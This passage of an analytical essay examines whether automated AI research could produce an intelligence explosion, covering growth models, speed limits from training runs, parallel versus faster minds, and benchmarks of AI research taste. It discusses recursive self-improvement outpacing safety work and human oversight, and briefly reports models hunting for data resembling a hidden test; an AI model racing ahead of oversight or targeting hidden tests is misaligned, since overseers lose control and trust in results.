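### Tasks that the AI researchers can't do

A workforce of fixed ability also has to be skilled enough to start an explosion. The research equation counts researchers as if they were all equally able, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

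Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing power does on the first kind. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks complement one another, so a glut of code doesn't make up for a shortage of good research plans. If AI labour became unlimited and free, people could concentrate on the remaining tasks, but those would still hold research back. With Tadepalli's main assumption about how well one task can replace another, the limits are as follows:

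| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Most research possible, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times as much |
| 90% | 370 times as much |
| 99% | 130,000 times as much |

In this model, improving efficiency alone eventually leads to a slowdown, because people can't do their share of the work any faster. Improving capability alone fails too, because it spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, which means the returns to each must be above 1. Tadepalli's main estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. That figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of judgement and the model leaves out experiments.

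Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the cases. This counts against the idea that running more copies could be enough to start an explosion, but it doesn't show that superhuman minds are needed. Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, so the estimate measures how much of the existing human job they can do. A system could get the maximum score without doing anything that people can't. If a system of fixed ability could do every research task at human level, humans would no longer be a bottleneck, and only the condition on efficiency would remain. Tadepalli's argument therefore supports the claim that the AI researchers must be general enough to do all of AI research, which is weaker than the quality requirement.

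Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close today's partly automated research is to the threshold. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For progress to accelerate without extra computing power or staff, each one-point increase has to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents became available. By this rough estimate, the feedback from better AI to faster research isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although the gain per point has been rising.

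### Are the gains really in labour?

The clearest support for the labour-and-speed view would be evidence that r is above 1 for efficiency gains alone, with no change in the quality of the minds. But quality and efficiency are hard to separate in the historical data, because cheaper training lets a company build the same model for less or a better one for the same money. Eth and Davidson note that the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly lowered costs, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 improved the model. They think new abilities have mattered much more than lower costs. Their formula counts a gain in ability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's total output of thought as a doubling of efficiency would, so r measures the two kinds of progress together.

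Tadepalli's definitions don't separate them either. A model that writes better code for the same cost counts as more efficient, and so would one that chose research directions better than any person. Under these definitions, a brilliant answer to a task is worth some number of adequate ones. Tadepalli finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, but it raises the problem of the first-year students again on a smaller scale.

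The computation needed for a fixed score on the science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. If we compare only that figure with the growth in research staff, r is about 1.4. This comes close to measuring efficiency at constant quality, but a model that needs less computation may match an older one on a test and still be worse at research. Developers also train small models partly on the output of larger and better ones, so some of the fall in computation may depend on an earlier gain in quality. If a laboratory stopped improving its best model, its small models might stop improving too.

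However, people made nearly all of these gains, and their natural ability hardly changed between 2012 and 2023. More researchers, with more chips, kept making AI more efficient. Researchers of ordinary human ability can therefore produce this kind of improvement. A defender of the quality requirement would have to argue instead that progress would slow down if the number of researchers depended on that progress.

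The toy model in which no researcher ever writes more than a paper a month describes an explosion driven only by more labour. Ord treats such models as something of a lower bound on the speed of progress. An AI workforce that can choose between cheaper minds and better ones should progress at least as fast as one that can only make cheaper ones. But the models assume that AI can do all of AI research from the start, and most leave out the need for experiments. If either assumption is wrong, real progress could be slower than the bound.

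A labour explosion might also fail to improve some abilities. Ord argues that even with unlimited computing power, today's kinds of AI system might not excel at work whose quality no program can check. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow abilities could improve explosively without the broad ones doing so. That would be an explosion in the amount of AI research and the efficiency of software, but perhaps not in intelligence as Good understood it.

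How far an explosion could go at fixed ability depends on how little computation a human-level AI researcher needs. Some parts of the software have obvious limits. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. Eth and Davidson expect the overall limit to be far away, because training the first AI systems that can do all of AI research will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. In the example with β at 0.6, a thousandfold improvement would cut the doubling time from six months to about a month and a half. A tenfold improvement would cut it only to a little under four months, and an explosion that ended there would be hard to distinguish from a few years of good progress.

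## How much can speed add by itself?

When a laboratory makes its AI software twice as efficient, it may be able to run its AI researchers twice as fast instead of running twice as many. One advantage of speed over numbers is that a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. But faster researchers can't shorten a three-month experiment, which limits how much speed can add.

### Computers that speed up their own designers

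Imagine computer designers who run on the computers they design. Computers have been doubling in speed every two years, and AI systems as able as human engineers now take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the times add up to four years:

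**2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4**

After ten doublings, the designers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and only a day and a half of the four years is left. The eleventh doubling takes 17 hours, though to the designers it feels like two years of work, as every doubling does.

Yudkowsky put the argument this way in 1996, and Chalmers traces it to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff's own model actually has more researchers, not faster ones, and Chalmers calls the result a "population explosion". A fixed yearly budget buys computers that do the work of computer scientists. As the research community grows, computing gets cheaper faster:

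**rate of change of c = R × x**

**rate of change of x = 0.173 × c × x**

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the budget. Both c and x are scaled to start at 1. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years if c stays at 1.

If R is 1, a year's budget at the starting prices buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. In the equations, the research community then becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21, so even a small budget only delays the explosion. Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, but he still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

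Both versions assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research (β = 0). Bloom and colleagues found a β of 0.2 for chips, which means each doubling needs 1.15 times as much research as the last. At that value, the series whose first doubling takes two years adds up to 4.7 years instead of four. If β is 1, every doubling takes two years, so there is no explosion.

The designers themselves also have to run on the new computers. Human engineers have worked with increasingly fast computers for decades, yet Moore's law kept roughly the same pace. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* asks how much more slowly Intel's engineers would have improved chips with only computers from 1998. He thought it would be very wrong to expect their progress to fall to the 1998 level. A faster computer speeds up only some of a human engineer's work, but it would speed up all the thinking of a designer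 that runs on it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how weak the feedback between knowledge and computing power could be and still produce a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, and computers produce the knowledge, knowledge grows only exponentially. But if the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec confirmed that a singularity follows if computing power grows with knowledge raised to any power above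 1, though it takes ten times as long to arrive with an exponent of 1.01 as with 1.1.

Hal Finney, who had worked out similar equations, objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating growing numbers of computers and people. A 1999 mailing-list reply, *Re: Hans Moravec*, quotes this objection and adds that such exercises are attempts to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. In Jones's equation, diminishing returns correspond to β and coordination losses to λ. Extra speed avoids much of the coordination loss but does not avoid diminishing returns.

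### Speed and intelligence

Chalmers pointed out that a speed explosion of this kind is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Each generation of AI systems could be twice as fast as the last but no more intelligent, or it could be 10 per cent more intelligent but take just as long to build the next.

Gains in speed can greatly shorten the time that gains in intelligence take. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, which would last 98 years at two years each. If each generation also runs twice as fast as the one before, all 49 would take just under four years. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed or intelligence, but he thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, so both could still go far beyond human levels.

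In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) imagined a speed explosion in a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If extra computing power sped up the minds and their surroundings equally, the minds would notice no change, because their conversations, their experiments and the virtual weather would all keep the same pace relative to their thoughts. They could detect the speedup only by observing the outside world, which would seem to slow down. People outside would see the society move faster and faster until they could no longer follow it.

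The minds would notice if only they or only their surroundings sped up. Faster minds would have longer to think about each observation but would get less information per hour of thinking. If their surroundings sped up instead, they would get more information for each decision but have less time to consider it. Hutter thought either change could improve their decisions, though probably only up to a point.

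Hutter concluded that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion, though he found it hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence. In noughts and crosses, thinking faster cannot improve on perfect play. In chess, a program that searched every possible continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly if it were fast enough. Extra speed can therefore improve decisions when a mind has a method that makes good use of it. Vinge's dog presumably has no such method for algebra. Hutter added that on realistic learning problems, many of today's methods stop improving before they reach the best answer, even with unlimited computation.

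An explosion that nobody inside would notice could still matter to everyone else. A community of ordinary scientists running at a million times normal speed would experience a century of ordinary progress, and people outside would receive the results in under an hour. The pace of technology would have exploded, even though nothing essential would have happened by Vinge's standard.

This works only if the scientists need nothing from the slower world outside. AI research comes closer to that than most sciences, because its experiments are computations. A faster chip speeds up both the AI researcher and the model the researcher is training, much as in Hutter's virtual world. If only the researchers' own software gets faster, they still have to wait for the same experiments. And for faster chips, they depend on factories in the world outside.

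### How short can each round get?

The four-year series depends on rounds of improvement that become shorter without limit. Ord worked out exactly when such a process leads to a singularity. If T<sub>n</sub> is the generation time of the nth round and ΔA<sub>n</sub> is the gain in ability that it brings, growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total.
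- The gains ΔA<sub>1</sub> + ΔA<sub>2</sub> + ΔA<sub>3</sub> + … add up without bound.

Infinitely many rounds of improvement can happen by some date only if the times they take add up to a finite total. Ord named this requirement the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher who wrote about infinitely many steps in a finite journey. Even if it is met, ability passes every finite level by that date only if the gains add up without limit.

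Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if the time per round approaches zero fast enough. Suppose the first round takes two years, and machines of the nth generation work n times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Ten years is enough for 82 rounds and twenty years for over 12,000, but no finite period is long enough for infinitely many. If machines of the nth generation are instead n<sup>2</sup> times as fast, all the rounds fit into 3.3 years.

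Ord gives a pair of more extreme examples. In the table, A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year.

| | Fails | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the nth round, in years | 1/n | 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> |
| Effect of the nth round | multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup> | adds 1/n to A |
| Time for infinitely many rounds | infinite | 100.6 years |
| A after two years and one month | a number with 620 digits | about 3 |
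| A after a hundred years | finite, but too large to write out | about 517 |

Only the process on the right reaches infinity, seven months after the hundred years are up. Yet the left-hand process would seem far more explosive to anyone living through it. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole infinite series of rounds, so we can infer very little from it about the first few.

If every round must take at least some minimum time, infinitely many rounds can't fit into a finite time, so a singularity is impossible however large the gains are. Growth can still be very fast. Suppose the computer designers can never double their speed in less than a month. They complete five doublings in just under four years, which makes them 32 times as fast. From then on their speed doubles every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 each year. This growth rate is constant, but it is much higher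 than at the start, when a doubling took two years.

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go roughly as follows. Progress would begin at the pace of human researchers, accelerate as rounds got shorter, grow exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off. If each round also brought a larger proportional gain than the last, growth would remain superexponential even with rounds of fixed length. For example, if a laboratory released a new model every month, and successive models were two, four and sixteen times as good as their predecessors, the doubling time would fall from a month to two weeks and then to one week. Ability would still be finite at every date, because only twelve rounds would fit in a year.

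Feedback loops seem very likely to have some minimum duration, though some already take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord doubts that such a loop could improve the AI much without changes to the model, and changing the model usually means training it.

### Waiting for training runs

Say that one cycle of research takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are waiting for training runs or experiments. Researchers who think 100 times as fast finish their 80 days of thinking in 0.8 days, but they still wait for 20. The cycle takes 20.8 days, so it is only 4.8 times as fast. No amount of extra speed can make it more than five times as fast. In general, if a share w of the cycle is waiting and thinking becomes s times as fast, then:

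**speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)**

| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 48 | 50 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster would make progress fifty times faster. This implies that they now spend only about 2 per cent of the cycle waiting, which seems optimistic for work that depends on large training runs. Waiting also takes up a larger share of the cycle as everything else speeds up. In the example with 20 days of waiting, its share rises from a fifth to 96 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI described a similar pattern in its own research, where it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of effort and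 become the main bottlenecks.

An experiment delays a researcher only if the next step depends on its result. A researcher with several projects can work on another one while a model trains. But nobody can use the next generation of AI researchers until it is trained, so each cycle of that feedback loop takes at least as long as the main training run.

A speed explosion requires training runs to get shorter, but they have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the leading language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. By its figures, training took 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 and 95 days for GPT-4 in 2023. Later runs took 100 days for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. The newest model on its list, LG's EXAONE 4.0 from July 2025, took 133 days.

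Laboratories choose how long to train, however. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but took slightly less time to train, because its developers used far more computing power at once. Laboratories also have a reason to avoid very long runs, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms and may have a better model by the same date. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* sets out to challenge a model in which the best length for a run is 1/g, where g is the annual rate of progress, compounded continuously. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips provide 1.35 times as much computation for the same money. Together these give a g of 1.4, so in this model a run should last no more than about 8.6 months. If runs keep getting longer on the trend up to 2025, the leading laboratories would reach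 that limit in about May 2027.

If AI researchers improved algorithms ten times as fast and chips kept improving at their present pace, the same formula would lower the limit to about a month. Eth and Davidson make the same point without the formula in their Forethought study. During very fast progress, a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished, so developers would choose shorter runs.

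Better algorithms could shorten training runs without making the models worse. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes thirty times as efficient. The laboratory uses a tenfold gain to make the next model larger and the remaining threefold gain to cut the run from two months to 20 days. If it could do this every time, the next runs would take about 7 days, 2 days and 18 hours, and the whole series, even if infinite, would fit into three months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

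Large efficiency gains do occur. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the training computation. If a developer used a fiftyfold saving entirely to shorten training, rather than to build a better model, a 90-day run would take less than two days on the same chips.

It is much harder to see how a laboratory could repeat such gains without limit. If each training run took a third as long as the one before, the eleventh run in Eth and Davidson's example would take about a minute and a half. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips can't do them all at once. Ord expects that training time can't fall below some minimum. Judging by the figures, it could fall a long way first, perhaps from months to days,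 which would be enough for several rounds of accelerating progress.

### One fast mind or many slow ones

A fast mind can do the work of a group by taking each member's task in turn, but a group can't match a fast mind when each step depends on the last. A mathematical argument might have 100 steps, each of which takes a day and depends on the one before. A hundred mathematicians would need 100 days, because nobody could start a step until the previous one was finished. One mathematician who thought 100 times as fast would need a day. If the job were instead to check 100 unrelated cases that took a day each, both the group and the fast mathematician would finish in a day.

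Research contains both kinds of work. A team can test many settings of a training method at the same time, but it can't sensibly plan the next experiment until it knows how the last one turned out. Many researchers working at once also repeat one another's work. With λ at 0.8, 100 times as many researchers do only about 40 times as much research. If the existing researchers and their experiments all run 100 times as fast, they do 100 times as much, because the speedup adds no extra people to duplicate work.

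This difference can decide whether progress accelerates. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.9, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.87 times as much research as the last. If a laboratory uses each doubling to run twice as many researchers, research goes 1.74 times as fast and progress gradually slows. If it instead makes the same researchers and their experiments twice as fast, progress gradually speeds up. The case for an explosion is therefore stronger with faster researchers than with more of them, as long as waiting doesn't become the main limit on progress.

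Solomonoff came to think that adding more minds helped less than he had assumed. In an afterthought to his 1985 essay, he wrote that two experts' knowledge would be worth more in a single head than in two people sharing a room. Two scientists who work separately do about twice as much as one, and when they talk, they can pass on only a small part of what each knows. He expected the parts of a single large machine to share all their knowledge, so he thought a machine with n times the capacity of a human would be much more than n times as productive. He offered no measurements to support this. The same reasoning applies to a fast mind, because it never has to explain its earlier work to a colleague.

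Having more researchers has some advantages over having faster ones. A hundred different people will try approaches that one person would never consider, though a hundred copies of the same AI system may not. The first AI systems to match human experts might also think more slowly than people do, as Eth and Davidson allowed, and laboratories would then have to rely on large numbers of them. Later systems could think faster than people. Eth and Davidson mention systems that do a month's worth of thinking each day, about thirty times human speed. If a fifth of the research cycle is spent waiting, that speed already makes research 4.4 times as fast, and going from thirty to a hundred times human speed adds little more.

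### A tenfold speed-up

Researchers who think 100 times as fast would have to cut the waiting to about 9 per cent of the original cycle to make the whole cycle ten times as fast. Experiments would have to be shorter, but training runs would not have to shrink to anything close to a minute and a half. Each year would then bring as much progress as ten years did before, but the curve of progress would keep its shape.

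Ord thinks such a speed-up could be dangerous even though it isn't an explosion. AI abilities might advance faster than safety research, a company's deliberations, or society's ability to respond. Some safety research could speed up too, if AI systems did it, but legislatures and company boards would still work at human speed. Each new model could also be a much larger step from the last, which would leave people less time to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. A laboratory with a three-month lead over its nearest rival would be two and a half years ahead at today's pace of progress.

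Solomonoff had considered an even larger change, a scientific community with a hundred times its present capacity. He listed developments from the previous hundred years, including relativity, aircraft, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. He thought any one of them might take a person years to understand.

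## Can more minds or faster minds do the work of better ones?

A person with enough paper and patience to simulate von Neumann by hand could also run the program of any better mind, though very slowly. The physicist David Deutsch argued more generally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything understandable, and that only speed and memory limit them. Computers can supply more of both, so on this view a quality superintelligence would just be a fast mind with a large memory.

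Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI, since "we already have billions of humans". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, answers that AI systems would be faster than people, easy to copy and better at working towards a single goal, and that those advantages could transform the world even if each system thought no better than a person. Universality therefore helps the labour-and-speed view, although Deutsch didn't use it that way.

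Simulating a better mind by hand would take enormous speed. Suppose a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> simple calculations a second. Someone doing one calculation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its thinking. They would also need its program, which is what researchers trying to build the first better-than-human mind are still looking for. Universality means the search isn't hopeless in principle, but how long it takes depends on how good their guesses are.

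### What a good guess is worth

Suppose a problem has ten steps with ten options at each, and only one of the ten billion possible sequences of choices works. A better researcher can see that five of the options at each step are hopeless, which leaves about ten million sequences to try. That is 1,024 times fewer, so a researcher without this judgement would have to work 1,024 times as fast to keep up.

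With 20 steps, the weaker researcher would have to be about a million times as fast. If both could try a million sequences a second, the better one would finish within about three years and the weaker one might need three million years. No fixed increase in speed can make up for the difference in judgement, because a problem with more steps always needs a larger increase.

This calculation assumes that nobody can tell a good choice from a bad one until the last step. The advantage of better judgement shrinks quickly if researchers can check their progress along the way. The table gives the largest number of trials needed for the 20-step problem.

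| When researchers can check their progress | Trials with ten options per step | Trials with five options per step | Advantage of better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 200 | 100 | 2 times |
| Every five steps | 400,000 | 12,500 | 32 times |
| Every ten steps | 20 billion | 20 million | 1,024 times |
| Only at the end | 10<sup>20</sup> | 95 trillion | about a million times |

Two ordinary researchers can match the better one if they can check every step, but no realistic number of them can if they can check only at the end.

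Speed can also make up for a missing insight when a slower method is certain to work. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay about AI that is only modestly better than people, retells a story in which von Neumann is given a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles, but someone who misses this shortcut can still find the distance by adding up the fly's infinitely many, ever shorter trips. Von Neumann supposedly answered at once and said he had summed the series.

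The essay argues that skill matters most in large projects, because its effects multiply. If a weaker programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. With five levels of planning and a factor of two at each, it would take 32 times as long. More workers or faster ones could make up for a factor of 32, but not for a step that none of them can do. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive at AI research. That depends on how often people miss breakthroughs they could have found in data they already have.

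A faster machine speeds up small and large problems by the same factor, whereas the advantage of a better method grows with the size of the problem. On small problems, the two can look the same from outside. Sorting ten names takes 45 comparisons if every pair is compared and about 30 with a good sorting method. For a million names, comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, and the good method takes about 20 million.

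### Trying a thousand times

Suppose an AI researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem at each attempt. A thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one solution, and three thousand have a 95 per cent chance. A laboratory that can afford three thousand copies, each making one independent attempt, is therefore as likely to solve the problem as a single researcher with a 95 per cent chance of solving it in one attempt.

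The attempts have to be independent, though. Copies of one AI system may all overlook the same idea, and if the solution depends on that idea, a million attempts will do no better than one.

Someone also has to recognise the correct solution. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and a reviewer accepts every correct solution but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of a thousand attempts, the reviewer accepts about one correct solution and ten wrong ones, so an accepted solution has about a 1 in 11 chance of being right. Out of ten thousand, the reviewer accepts about ten correct solutions and a hundred wrong ones, and the chance is still 1 in 11. Beyond a certain point, only a better reviewer helps. In mathematics, extra attempts remain useful because a properly working proof-checking program never accepts a wrong proof.

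A larger human population can also produce better minds because people differ in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. The most able person in a larger population should therefore be more able, though a thousandfold increase in numbers brings only a modest improvement. Copying one AI system doesn't have this effect, because identical copies all have the same ability.

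PhilGoetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, doubted that larger populations had helped even this much. He argued that there may be a thousand or ten thousand times as many composers today as in eighteenth-century Vienna, with better training, but we don't have a thousand Mozarts. Using four lists of important advances, he estimated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly as much as the number of scientists grew. He blamed this on important work going unrecognised, since scientists can read only so many papers and mostly read the ones that others already cite.

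These lists are a weak measure, because whoever compiles one may choose about the same number of advances from every generation, however many there were. A commenter who had done experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, gave a different explanation, which was that many people could do the first experiments, while later ones needed several perfectly clean layers stacked with great precision. The commenter also doubted that science would keep its present pace if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s. But if PhilGoetz's explanation is right, a laboratory with a million AI researchers would have serious trouble finding the few good results among a huge number of mediocre ones.

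### Measured exchange rates

Kasparov beat thousands of online opponents in 1999, which suggests that even a very large group can fail to match one better player. Chess programs, however, get stronger by examining more positions, because they can compare the results of each line of play on a common scale, which people arguing in a forum don't have.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured how far search can replace a better player. He trained AI systems to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and varied how much training they had and how many continuations they examined before each move. Increasing training tenfold improved play as much as increasing search about fifteenfold. This rate was fairly steady, but Hex has simple rules and a clear winner, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

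Language models can also make up for lower ability with more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a DeepSeek model on real software faults, and it repaired 15.9 per cent of them at the first attempt. When it made 250 attempts at each fault, at least one attempt succeeded for 56 per cent of them. The best system at the time repaired 43 per cent with a single attempt. This gain depends on having tests that pick out the successful repair. On problems without an automatic check, Brown and his colleagues tried choosing the most common answer or having another model score the answers, and neither method improved much after a few hundred attempts.

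The attempts in those experiments were separate. Teams of AI agents can also divide up a task and talk to one another, but talking uses up part of their budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared teams with single agents that had the same budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, teams with a coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. The teams and single agents were built on the same models, so these experiments don't show how large a team would have to be to match a better model.

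Something like teamwork can also happen inside one model when a reasoning model acts out a debate between points of view. Junsol Kim and colleagues (2026) studied these debates in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. According to Evans and colleagues, the debates, rather than longer thinking alone, explain the models' advantage on hard problems.

All these points of view come from the same model, so the debate can't add knowledge the model lacks, and presumably helps by catching mistakes. At least part of what we call better thinking may therefore be ordinary thinking that is better organised, which supports the labour-and-speed view. But the models learned to organise their thinking through training, so a laboratory might not get the same benefit by putting more copies of a model without that training in a conversation.

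### Can AI systems choose good experiments?

A million AI researchers can't each try a thousand ideas if every trial needs scarce computing power, so research taste matters in choosing which ideas to try. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) divided taste into two skills. *Strategic taste* is choosing a problem, or noticing that an odd result deserves attention. *Tactical taste* is designing experiments and interpreting the results. Mahajan and colleagues thought taste would be especially important in automated AI research because a model that picks the right experiments learns more from the same computing power.

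*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested tactical taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes all the code and runs the experiment on one AI chip, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

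Taste is measured by how little chip time a model needs to reach an expert's result, so a model that does it in half the time scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, scored 2.3, though with only eight tasks the 95 per cent range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The older models often found one workable solution and then spent the rest of the run adjusting its settings. Some newer ones still have habits that a good human researcher would avoid. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

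*TasteVal* also measures what it costs to substitute more thinking for a better model. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or the current experiment had finished. It then read more widely, wrote down predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It used chip time about 1.38 times as efficiently as before, and was no longer distinguishable from Opus 5.5 on the test. But it cost 53 per cent more than before, and 42 per cent more than using Opus 5.5.

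The estimate of 1.38 is uncertain, and the true effect could be zero. If the rate held, making up for a sixteenfold difference in taste with extra thinking would multiply costs by about 39. The real figure would probably be higher, because a model that already thinks at length gains less from thinking longer. More thinking can therefore replace a slightly better model at a reasonable cost, but it is a poor substitute for a much better one.

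Dividing the work between two agents brought no measurable benefit. Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 when it did both the research and the coding, and 0.84 when a separate agent wrote the code. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the single agent cost about half as much. Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work to separate taste from coding skill, not to build the best possible team.

### Did the best models invent anything?

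Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 final solutions by originality. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined known parts, and some substantially changed one of the parts. None contained an important part that was new to the research literature. The model also examined about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones, and found nothing new there either.

The human experts didn't invent anything new in this sense. A fifth of their solutions followed known recipes, 72 per cent combined known parts and 8 per cent changed a known part. The result therefore doesn't reveal a human ability that the models lack. With 40 hours of chip time, choosing well among known ideas was apparently the best approach for everyone. So a high score on the test is no evidence that a model could find the kind of new idea an intelligence explosion might eventually need.

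The models also had a clear measure of success, because the coding agent reported a score for every solution. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance. The comparison with human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score. But we should expect a drop like this if much of the models' success comes from quick and reliable feedback.

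Good taste could still make the feedback loop stronger than extra labour alone would. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, without counting taste, that AI labour raises research productivity by about 9 per cent for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while an intelligence explosion would need 15 per cent. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that since December 2025 each point has also made experiments about 15 per cent more productive. If that gain also held at the leading laboratories and AI did all the research, the two effects together would be enough under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the two effects would be enough only under the more favourable assumptions, and only if experiments took less than about 30 per cent of spending.

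### Judging research without a score

Models did much worse in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked them to judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The test used 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers had confidently rated far apart. For each pair, the models had to say which proposal the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60 per cent correct. Guessing would get 50 per cent, and *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would get 77. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

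Taken at face value, one test finds AI better than the best human expert at research taste and the other finds it barely better than guessing. They differ in several ways that could explain this:

- *TasteVal* measures how well the experiments turned out, while *TASTE* measures agreement with people's opinions. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, so their preferences are an uncertain guide to which research would succeed.
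- A model in *TasteVal* can make a poor choice, see the result and try again. In *TASTE*, it has to judge an idea that nobody has carried out.
- Models had up to five days for each task in *TasteVal*. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the human researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

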